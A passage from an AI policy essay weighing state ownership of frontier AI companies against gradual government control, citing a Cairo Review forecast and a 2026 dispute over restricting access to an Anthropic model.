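State ownership would also stop a developer from citing trade secrets to withhold information from the government's own evaluators, and would ease the pressure to rush a release.

But state ownership would also remove the company's ability to refuse. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance, and lose a customer, only because the government did not own it. People who think Hegseth was right will count this in favour of nationalisation, but it is a serious objection for anyone who worries about how a future government might use the most capable AI. A public laboratory run by that same government would not solve the problem.

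The main alternative to state ownership is gradual control, often called soft nationalisation. Its proponents argue that the government mostly wants control over specific matters, such as hacking, weapons and exports to China, and can get it by combining reporting rules, security requirements, contracts and limits on release. They say it would take over a company only as a last resort, because the companies are enormous, their AI work is tied up with the rest of their business, and American politicians generally prefer private competition. The Cairo Review predicts much the same path, with officials first demanding information, then attaching conditions to releases, then drawing companies into classified work. It lists four developments that could push Washington further: a sudden leap in capability, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence and a Chinese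 breakthrough.

This forecast fits 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's, but legal and financial obstacles matter less in an emergency. If officials became convinced that one company was about to build something that could overpower the country's defences, the cost of compensation would probably not deter them.

Gradual control can also give officials power before they have the knowledge to use it well. In June 2026 the government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review says officials gave no evidence or details, and that the warning reportedly came from Amazon's cloud division. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic and also makes its own models. The government had no public laboratory that could determine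 which company was right.
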